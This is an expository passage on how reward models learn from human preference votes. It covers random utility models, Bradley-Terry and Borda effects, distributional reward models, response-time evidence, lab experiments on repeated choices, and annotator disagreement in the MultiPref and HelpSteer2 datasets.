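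This result assumes that people without a preference pick either answer with equal probability. If they tend to pick the longer answer instead, the vote share also misstates which way the real preferences lean. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log odds of a vote as the margin multiplied by the voter's attention, plus a default that pulls toward one answer regardless of its merits. An even split may then mean a margin of zero, a margin of 2 that nobody attended to, or a margin of 2 cancelled by a default of −2. If attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of scores fits any set of vote shares, so more votes of the same kind don't help. Some defaults are easy to expose in other ways. For example, if annotators habitually pick the answer on the left, swapping the two answers will reverse their votes.

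### Raiffa's trips to Paris and Rome

A similar problem can arise within one person. Luce recounts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which someone choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each about half the time. The person would always choose Paris with an extra $20 over Paris without it, but would still choose Paris with the $20 over Rome only about half the time.

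No utility function of Debreu's kind fits these choices. If Paris and Rome have equal utility, then Paris with $20 exceeds both in utility by the same amount. Equal differences in utility must give equal choice probabilities, but the probability of choosing Paris with $20 is near 100% against Paris alone and near 50% against Rome.

Thurstone's law can fit the example because it allows the appeal of one option to be correlated with the appeal of another. Suppose that the appeal of each city varies from day to day, independently of the other, with a standard deviation worth $1,000. The difference between the cities then has a standard deviation of about $1,400, so adding $20 to Paris raises its share from 50% to 50.6%. But the appeal of Paris with $20 rises and falls with the appeal of Paris alone. The difference between those two options is always $20, so the choice is always Paris with $20.

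On this account, an even split still means that Paris and Rome have equal value on average, but it measures the gap between them only relative to the day-to-day spread. An even split of 100 choices shows that the average values lie within about $350 of each other. On most days the traveler would still give up far more than $20 to go to one city rather than the other, so the split doesn't show that the traveler is indifferent between the trips on any given day.

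The traveler may instead be unable to compare the two cities, like the reader who could not weigh brevity against completeness. Repeated choices might look the same in both cases, and also if the traveler found the trips almost exactly equal. Offering $20 with one trip would decide the choice only in the last case, so a small improvement can identify near-equality when repeated choices alone cannot.

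The road-trip summaries could be like Paris and Rome. If so, deleting a redundant word from the shorter one would make almost every voter prefer it to the old version, but would gain it almost no votes against the summary that mentions the route.

### Why votes do not fix the size of the uncertainty

A natural response is to use a distributional reward model, which outputs a spread as well as a score. If the values of A and B are normal and independent, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, Thurstone's law gives the predicted vote share as

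$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal curve. As in any random utility model, multiplying everything by the same positive number changes no prediction. Means 1 apart with standard deviations of 0.5 predict the same 92% share as means 4 apart with standard deviations of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that no amount of voting can distinguish between such models.

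Votes do carry some information about relative spreads. If answers A and B both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, they split the vote evenly against each other, as they would with any other spreads. But against a third answer with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, A gets 92% of the votes and B gets only 63%. A model could learn from this that B's value varies more than A's, but not whether the standard deviations are 0.5 and 3 or 5 and 30.

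The problem is worse because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so no vote directly connects the scale for a question about travel with the scale for one about marriage. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a separate scale for each prompt and finds that a single comparison can never determine it. Known margins in fixed units are sometimes enough to determine it. Fang and colleagues instead add labels that show whether each answer, judged on its own, passes two quality thresholds.

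A spread for each answer also cannot represent Raiffa's traveler if the values are independent. The traveler always prefers Paris with $20 to Paris alone, so the spread of Paris would have to be tiny compared with $20, and the same goes for Rome. But then adding $20 to either trip would also settle the choice between Paris and Rome, which it does not. A model of these choices must represent how the values of two answers vary together, as Thurstone's correlation does. This matters for language models because many answer pairs are near-copies, and readers who disagree about a whole style of answer may all agree on which of two answers in that style is better.

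### What Bradley-Terry learns when people differ

So far, equal vote shares have meant equal average values, but this depends on the random part being symmetric. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a counterexample. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the vote splits evenly in both worlds. Any method that uses only votes must therefore give the same output in both, and in at least one it will fail to rank the answer with the higher average first.

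Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the voter's identity, the instructions the voter was following, or a passing mood. They ask what a Bradley-Terry model learns if people differ in these ways, votes are unlimited, and people compare all pairs of answers equally often.

A reward model's training loss is lowest when each answer's predicted vote shares against all the other answers add up to the same total as its observed shares. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted total, so answers with higher observed totals end up with higher scores. The model therefore ranks answers by their average vote share against the alternatives. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

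Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference from average value with three answers:

- **A** is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%.
- **B** is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and 1 to the remaining 10%.
- **C** is worth 2 to everyone.

The average values of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. An answer's Borda count is its average vote share, counting one half for the answer against itself. This gives 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. B ranks first, although most people prefer A to B and A's average value is more than twice B's.

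Fitting Bradley-Terry to these shares gives B a score about 0.15 above A's. The model therefore predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because the model has only one score per answer to fit three vote shares, and B's large win over C pulls B's score up. With votes on A and B alone, the model would exactly fit the 60% share for A.

This limits what the theorem implies for real reward models. Annotators usually compare each answer with only one other, so a model flexible enough to treat every pair separately would reproduce the vote shares. The Borda count becomes relevant as the model generalizes, for example if it learns one score for "long and complete" answers from comparisons with many other kinds of answer.

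The Borda count is also open to manipulation. In the example, if the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.53, and A would win with 0.57. So an annotator who wanted to influence a chatbot would have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each, with some probability of small differences. This means that people disagree about every answer to the same extent. The condition is plausible for a panel rating similar summaries, but not for a dataset that mixes spelling corrections with advice on disciplining pets.

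The Borda count can differ from the average in a predictable way, because it counts how many alternatives an answer beats in each person's ranking but ignores by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2, but the vote is 80 to 20 against. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that average value is always the better guide, since it could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

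### What a distributional model found

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation and uses the formula above. The other assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Both are meant to capture hidden context rather than epistemic uncertainty.

They first tested the idea on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was simply the number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. An ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average values. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

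The second test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer for half of its comparisons and the less harmful answer for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't told which instruction applied, but at first it could infer this from the prompts, because the harmlessness half consisted largely of attempts to provoke bad behavior. The team therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

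To measure hidden context, the team calculated the fraction of the total variation in value that came from differences between the answers' means. The rest came from the spread around each mean. For the mean-and-variance model, this fraction was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The corresponding fractions for the ten-score model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, so the ambiguity of scale does not affect it.

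Both models detected a division that the team had created by mixing two instructions, but it is less clear whether they would detect a divided population in ordinary data. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's momentary errors as hidden context too, so a wide distribution may mean that readers disagree with one another or that each reader is inconsistent.

The team also tried using the spread against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, such as an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. They checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They then replaced the mean score with a pessimistic one, the first percentile of the distribution, which lowers the score of any answer with a wide spread.

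| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, scored by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means, so outputting a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from penalizing the spread. That penalty makes sense for answers that are helpful to some readers but dangerous by another standard. However, it would also lower the score of an answer that mentions the Pell Grant, because the mention is very valuable to some students and mildly annoying to the rest.

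### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and economists have used this regularity to recover information that votes leave out. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the known result that, without assumptions about the random part of utility, choices alone reveal nothing about which option has the higher average utility. In its example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a safe payment of 1 and a lottery with a 5% chance of paying 20. They choose the safe payment 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility because when they prefer it, they prefer it by a large margin.

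Their theorem shows how timing can expose such cases. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ be the fraction of those choices that people make within time $t$. Define $F_B(t)$ in the same way for B. Then A has at least as high an average utility as B if

$$p\,F_A(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad\text{for all } t$$

The left side is the share of all voters who have chosen A by time $t$, and the right side is the share who have chosen B. A must therefore be tied or ahead at every moment, not only in the final count. If A is also strictly ahead at some moment, its average utility is strictly higher. If A leads at some moments and B leads at others, the theorem does not determine which has the higher average utility.

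The proof assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Everyone who chooses within one second therefore has a utility difference above some size, and everyone who chooses within two seconds has one above some smaller size. If A is never behind B in the number of choices made so far, then for every size of difference, at least as many people prefer A by that much or more as prefer B by that much or more. The average difference must then favor A or be zero. The proof doesn't require knowing how many units of utility correspond to one second.

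When people split evenly between A and B, A has the higher average utility if the people who choose it decide systematically faster. Response times therefore distinguish the two worlds in the counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues. B's supporters decide sooner in the world where B is worth 3 to them and −1 to its opponents, while the opponents decide sooner in the world where those values are 1 and −3. If the response times for A and B have identical distributions, the average utilities are equal.

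The theorem assumes that a larger difference in utility always means a faster choice, and that the relation between difference and speed is the same for both answers. In a population, people may differ in their general speed, but their speed must be unrelated to what they prefer. If impatient readers decide faster and also like shorter answers, the timing will exaggerate the value of short answers. Data on a single pair can never refute these assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that some model that satisfies them fits any combination of votes and response times for two options.

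If the random part is symmetric, as in Bradley-Terry, the condition always holds for the option with the higher average, so the method loses nothing compared with the standard one. Random delays don't change this as long as they are independent of the preferences and the random part can take any value. The condition also holds for data from the standard psychological model of decision-making, in which the brain accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold.

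Equal averages do not distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one, but comparing overall response speed can. In the example at the start of this section, the median gap between the two options at the moment of choice, including the random part, is 1.1 in the indifferent population and 3.0 in the divided one. If gaps and speed are related in the same way in both populations, the divided one will decide faster. Benkert and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict which groups would respond more strongly to an intervention, using only choices and response times from before it. Groups with more people near indifference should respond more, and the predictions were right in the overwhelming majority of comparisons. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses survey response times to rank groups by how strongly they prefer something.

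Response times are harder to interpret when people annotate chatbot answers, because annotators spend most of the time reading. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that separating decision time from reading time is a challenge outside the laboratory. Some researchers have nonetheless trained reward models on response times.

### Data that separate the four causes

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary votes for most of the dataset and repeated votes on a smaller sample, so a team need not gather extra data on every pair. In their simulations, each pair had 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 observations of each additional kind. Ordinary votes alone did little better than chance at separating wavering voters, lasting division and hidden abstentions. Adding either repeated votes or an option to abstain helped distinguish some of these cases, but only adding both reliably separated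 all three.

Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" are better than a single "abstain" button, which would still mix the two groups. Response times can also be ambiguous, because an annotator who clicks without reading may be as quick as one with a firm opinion. The table lists what each kind of data should look like if one cause accounts for most of an even split.

| Extra data | Lapses | Near-tie | Divided population | Inability to compare |
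|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vote by the same people | About half repeat their vote | About half repeat their vote | Most repeat their vote | Depends on whether people stick to an arbitrary choice |
| Small improvement to one answer | Little change in the share | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" | No clear pattern | Many choose "equally good" | Few use either | Many choose "cannot compare" |
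| Votes by the same people on obvious pairs | Many errors | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors |
| Votes by the same people on similar pairs | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | The same people tend to side together | Probably no stable pattern |
| Time to decide after reading | Unrelated to the answers | Slow | Fast | Probably slow |

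## Laboratory experiments on repeated choices

The most direct way to find out whether inconsistent choices are errors is to ask one person the same question again. Economists and psychologists have done this since the 1940s, mostly with gambles. A gamble has stated prizes and probabilities, so an experimenter can estimate how much two options differ in value without relying on which one the person chooses.

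### Bets on poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, offered people the same small bets repeatedly. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) report in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* that nine Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen took part for about four months. For each bet, participants saw a card showing a poker hand and an amount of money. They could refuse the bet or stake five cents on beating the hand with a roll of five dice. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students could gamble with their pay of $1 an hour and keep what they won. The students insisted on fair odds, while the Guardsmen accepted worse ones.

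A person with a fixed minimum would refuse every offer below it and accept every offer above it. Instead, people accepted a bet more and more often as the offer improved. Mosteller and Nogee treated someone as indifferent at the amount $x$ that they accepted half the time. They then applied expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of winning is $p$ and refusing has a utility of zero, then

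$$p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(-5¢) = 0$$

Setting the utility of losing five cents at −1 gives a prize $x$ a utility of $u(x) = (1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of winning at which someone accepts the bet half the time. If that chance is one in three, the prize has a utility of 2.

Like Thurstone's law, this calculation treats two options as equally good if choices split evenly between them. But the gradual rise does not show why people's choices varied. They may have misjudged the bets from moment to moment, or they may have decided to accept middling offers some of the time.

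### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tried to tell these explanations apart. They asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between gambles, each with four equally likely prizes. Prizes were in tokens worth five cents each. The computer picked one round at random for payment, which removed the usual reason for spreading choices across several gambles.

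In the first part, students saw each of ten questions four times, with other questions in between and no warning about repeats. On one of the four times, they could also pay one token to let a simulated coin flip decide. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and were told about the repetition in advance.

Some questions were "easy" because one gamble was clearly better, and some were "hard" because neither was. In a third group, one option was at least as good as the other whatever happened, which economists call dominance. The table gives examples, with the share of students who did not give the same answer all three times they saw the question.

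| Type | First option (tokens) | Second option (tokens) | Gap in average prize | Changed, far apart | Changed, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 98 for certain | 103 for certain | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30 or 30 | 5, 5, 5 or 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90 or 90 | 32, 45, 45 or 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51 or 81 | 19, 32, 38 or 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

Ninety percent of students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did so when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the changes were on hard questions. Twenty-nine percent of students paid for a coin flip at least once.

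The rates for individual questions are more useful for comparison with annotation. On the four hard questions, an average of 46% of students changed their answer at least once in three answers when the repetitions were far apart. If a person picks one option with probability $q$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one change in three answers is $3q(1-q)$, and the chance that any two answers differ is $2q(1-q)$. A 46% rate over three answers therefore corresponds to about 31% over two. Agranov and Ortoleva chose the hard questions because people in a pilot study split almost evenly on them. If different people disagree half the time, persistent disagreement is about 0.4 on Saravanan and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. So even on gambles, a nearly equal split came partly from people wavering and partly from lasting differences in taste.

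Agranov and Ortoleva argue that most of the switching was deliberate. Someone's mood or reading of a gamble might change over half an hour, but is unlikely to change within seconds when they know the question is the same. When students answered the same hard question three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the next two. Two seconds is about as long as it took to move the mouse, so they apparently did not reconsider. Asked why they had switched, 79% of those who did gave a deliberate reason, usually hedging or diversification. Another 12% said they had changed their minds, and only one person reported being indifferent. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

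The argument holds only if a person's random part stays fixed between consecutive repetitions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model with a new random part for each answer would also fit their data.

### How much closeness explains

Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether small differences in expected utility alone could explain why students gave inconsistent answers. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from a separate investment task and calculated the gap in expected utility for every question. The gaps predicted changes in answers poorly. The predicted probability of a change was roughly 40 to 50 percentage points higher for questions labelled "hard", even after accounting for the gaps. Among hard questions, the effect of the gap depended on the assumed form of the utility function.

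Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, object that the labels "easy" and "hard" already measured closeness. The gap in average prize was between 15 and 60 tokens on the easy questions and never more than 7.25 on the hard ones. Because no questions had gaps in between, a regression cannot properly separate the effect of the label from that of the gap. They therefore ran an experiment with 103 students in Zurich, using 30 new pairs to fill the range between easy and hard. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 other choices, to avoid measuring the gap and testing its effect on the same data. Students were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across pairs.

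So closeness can still explain averages, but it explains individual cases much less well. The estimated gap explains only about 5% of the variation in how consistently a particular student answered a particular pair. On the seven pairs from the original experiment, it explains 8%, and adding the labels for hard and dominated questions raises this to 25%. The labels may measure closeness better than the estimated gaps do, or they may reflect some other feature that makes a question hard.

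Dominated pairs show that there is such a feature. Nobody in the original experiment wavered between 98 and 103 tokens, but 45% changed their answer on a hard question with almost the same gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same pattern and accept that it contradicts models that add a separate random part to each value. The pattern makes more sense if the random part is in the person's attitude to risk, which may vary from day to day, because 103 tokens are better than 98 whatever that attitude is. Raiffa's traveler, who always takes the extra $20 but wavers between Paris and Rome, behaves the same way.

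*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the experiment with new gambles and 109 students in Rome to find out what makes a choice hard. On hard pairs, 38% of choices differed from the student's first choice when the repetitions were spread out, and 27% when they came in a row. The odds of a change were more than twice as high when the features of the gambles conflicted, for example when one had the better chance of the top prize but also the greater risk of winning nothing. The paper concludes that closeness in average prize does not matter, but only its first regression supports this. In two later regressions, students changed their choices less often when the averages were further apart.

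The main lesson for reward models is that Bradley-Terry's assumption of equal dispersions looks wrong. The random difference between two options seems to vary little when one is better in every respect and a lot when each has its own strengths. Bradley-Terry would therefore assign a huge margin to the choice between 98 and 103 tokens and a small margin to the hard question, even though the gaps are similar. People can split almost evenly despite a substantial average difference if the comparison involves a difficult trade-off.

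### Coin flips and wide ranges

Some experiments let participants choose to randomize, instead of inferring that preference from repeated choices. *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) began with German university applicants, who had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which would count. The overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 14% submitted inconsistent rankings without a strategic reason. In the laboratory, 28% of participants gave different answers when they made the same choice twice and one randomly selected answer counted. When the researchers offered a free coin flip, 53% took it.

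The gap between 28% and 53% is weaker evidence against a link between inconsistency and a wish to randomize than Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest. Someone who wants an even chance and picks at random each time will give different answers only half the time when asked twice. If 53% of people behaved like this, about 27% would contradict themselves.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured the range of values over which people want to mix two options. They gave people a list of choices between a gamble, which paid $20 or nothing with equal chances, and a sure amount that increased from row to row. In each row, people entered a number from 0 to 10 to set their chance of getting the sure amount. Under expected utility, a mixture is never better than both of its parts, so people should mix in at most one row, where they are exactly indifferent. On average, they mixed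 for all sure amounts between $5.30 and $11.90. Only 21% of people never mixed in the three questions of this kind.

This is hard to call near-indifference, because if $5.30 is about as good as the gamble, $11.90 should be clearly better, yet the extra $6.60 did not settle the choice. When the same people had to choose one side in each row of an ordinary list, they switched to the sure amount, on average, near the middle of their range. Forcing a choice therefore produced what looked like exact indifference at a single amount and hid how wide the range was.

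Whether people choose to mix also depends on how that choice is presented. The 2022 overview cites an experiment in which people used a button less than 10% of the time when it said "I am not sure what to choose" and gave them one of the two options at random. An annotation team that counts clicks on a similar button could therefore underestimate how many people are unsure.

### Noise, deliberate mixing and inability to compare

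Researchers have three main explanations for these results. The first is noisy valuation, as in the random utility models.

Under the second explanation, people want the mixture itself. Agranov and Ortoleva describe someone who can value a gamble in several ways and cautiously uses the lowest value. Suppose one gamble is worth $10 by the first valuation and $2 by the second, while another is worth $2 by the first and $10 by the second. The lowest value of each is $2. An even mixture of the two is worth about $6 by either valuation, so this person prefers it to both gambles.

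The third explanation is that people mix their choices because they cannot compare the options and so have no reason to settle on either. This fits the wide ranges, and most participants gave Dwenger and colleagues reasons of this kind.

To test the second explanation, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked their Zurich students to choose between the same gambles in two ways. The students first made each choice four times, with other questions in between. They then picked an urn with four balls, which let them choose one gamble for certain or a mixture in steps of 25%. If the students had chosen inconsistently to carry out a preferred mixture, the proportions in the two tasks should be similar. The students chose a mixture in 945 cases, and the proportions matched in only 15% of them. Because four choices are a small sample, even students choosing at random in their preferred proportions would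 match only about 41% of the time. In 61% of the cases, the student had earlier picked the same gamble all four times, which random mixing would produce only about 25% of the time.

This is good evidence that people do not usually waver because they want a mixture of answers. It is weaker evidence about repetitions in a row, where students know they can divide their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people then prefer to randomize, but suspect that announcing the repetitions may encourage people to vary their answers.

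They also found little demand for coin flips that cost money. In an online experiment with 221 people, participants chose a free flip 12% of the time and one with a fee of 10 to 50 pence 4.5% of the time. About a quarter of them paid at least once, close to the 29% in the original experiment. A sizeable minority of people therefore sometimes pay to avoid choosing, but they do so rarely.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, recruited 900 people online. In the main version of the experiment, people used a slider to mix two gambles, then divided the weight between their own mixture and one of the original gambles. Anyone who had made the mixture because they liked it best should put all the weight on it. Fewer than 15% of mixed answers passed this test, even with some allowance for imprecision, while random slider positions would pass 18% of the time. When the instructions said that earlier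 mixtures would reappear, 24% passed, so some people may have failed the main version only because they did not recognize their own mixture.

Adeney classifies about 76% of mixed answers as noisy choice, which overstates the evidence for noise. An answer qualifies if the person leans toward the same side both times, but an exactly even mixture in the first part qualifies whatever the person does next. About 31% of the mixed answers were exactly even. Adeney's figures imply that about 65% of the rest qualified, compared with 55% for random slider positions.

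People in the study could also skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture. They skipped only 9% of questions in the first part, and most who skipped one later answered a related question. Adeney takes this as evidence that inability to compare the options is not the main cause of mixing. However, skipping meant accepting an unknown gamble, and someone who cannot rank two options may still prefer to choose the mixture themselves, so this explanation has had the weakest test of the three.

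### From gambles to pairs of texts

If annotators were as inconsistent on contested pairs of texts as students were on hard gambles, nearly a third of their votes on those pairs would change when they voted again. The rate for annotators may be different, but the comparison shows why a single vote on a contested pair may be a poor record of even the annotator's own preference.

Hedging is the part of these results least likely to carry over to annotation. Of the students who deliberately changed their answers, about 70% mentioned diversification or differences in risk. Those reasons make sense when a computer will pay out one choice at random, but annotators do not win the summary they pick. The closest evidence on choices without gambling comes from two short tests by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which students answered one question three times in a row. In one test, 34% of 47 students changed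 their answers when choosing between more money now and a larger total later. In the other, 42% of 57 students did so when choosing between an equal division among three people and a larger but very unequal one. These choices involved real money too, but they show that people also waver over trade-offs between time and money or between fairness and total gain.

Text comparisons often involve such trade-offs. The road-trip summaries differ in brevity and completeness, so their even split could resemble a hard gamble more than a choice between two nearly equal sums. Choosing between two summaries that differ only by a corrected typo is more like choosing between 103 tokens and 98. However, no one has a measure for texts, like the average prize for gambles, that shows which gaps are small. A team could get some idea of a gap's size by improving one summary in steps and repeating the small-improvement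 test after each step, until the same annotator consistently picks the improved summary.

Repeated votes also need more care than the theory implies. In the online experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 90% of participants noticed that pairs were repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. People who deliberately alternate distort the results in the opposite direction, because they contradict themselves more often than if they chose at random. Texts are probably easier to recognize than sets of four numbers, so spacing out the repetitions may not be enough to make the votes independent.

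People differ in how much they mix. Adeney cites an experiment that asked the same questions many times in a row, in which 17% of participants never mixed and 52% always did. The 2022 overview reports that the tendency to mix carried over between gambles and strategic games. A low repeat rate on one pair may therefore reflect who voted on it, so a team should compare each annotator's consistency on that pair with their consistency on other pairs.

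## Annotation records: how often annotators split, and why

Few preference datasets preserve individual annotators' votes, but Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the votes for two datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on many pairs of answers in both, though the reasons are harder to establish.

### Two datasets with several votes per pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair. They could call the answers tied or rate one as slightly or significantly better.

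HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five annotators per pair. The annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

"Diverging Preferences" calls a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and these pairs are the most likely to reflect a divided population.

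Zhang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0 means agreement is at the level expected by chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The values are low for both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The difference between them is hard to interpret because the datasets use different prompts, numbers of annotators and ways of recording a preference.

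### How little four votes reveal

A 3-to-1 vote can make a pair count as diverging, so a diverging pair isn't necessarily contested. A 2-to-2 vote doesn't prove that a pair is contested either, because four people can split evenly by chance. If a share $p$ of people would pick one answer and the rest would pick the other, four people chosen at random all agree with probability $p^4 + (1-p)^4$ and split evenly with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$.

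| True vote share | All four agree | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 49.9% | 34.6% |
| 75% | 32.0% | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

When four annotators vote on each pair, one in eight pairs with an even split among annotators overall will get a unanimous vote, and about one in five pairs where 75% of annotators favor one answer will get a 2-to-2 vote. If a dataset contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair, 36% of the pairs with a 2-to-2 vote would have a clear favorite, and 28% of the pairs with a unanimous vote would be evenly split.

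Very different datasets could produce MultiPref's 39% divergence rate. About a quarter of MultiPref's annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank*. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator had that same chance of marking a tie, and otherwise an 83% chance of choosing the favored answer. About 40% of pairs would then get at least one vote for each answer, even though opinion would not be close to evenly split on any pair. The real dataset surely contains both clear and contested pairs, but the divergence rate doesn't show the proportion of each.

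Agreement rates also don't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. The 72% agreement between annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project could mean that annotators split 83% to 17% on every pair, or that they all agreed on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, independent annotators agreed on only 59% of 154 pairs.

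Small panels also make it hard to show that groups of people differ. *Whose Gold?* compares the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref on the 2,885 pairs where both experts gave the same verdict and so did both crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but chance alone could produce a rate like this. If, on every pair, 82% of experts and 82% of crowdworkers preferred the same answer and the rest preferred the other, two agreeing experts and two agreeing crowdworkers would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time.

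Despite the reversals, *Whose Gold?* ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order whichever group's votes it used. But a reward model learns from the individual pairs, where the reversals remain.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair. The table shows how common each cause was among diverging pairs.

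| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on gold or silver necklaces, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
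| Complexity | Simpler and more technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
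| Limits of the model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled equation | 4% | 4% |

The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset, which means many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why safety disagreements appear there and not in HelpSteer2.

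Zhang and colleagues' examples show that people could reasonably prefer either answer in many pairs, but their method cannot establish how often annotators split because of taste rather than error. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, not by asking the annotators. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a possible reason for almost any split. Labeling unanimous pairs in the same way would help test these explanations. If length differed just as often in those pairs, it would explain little about the splits.

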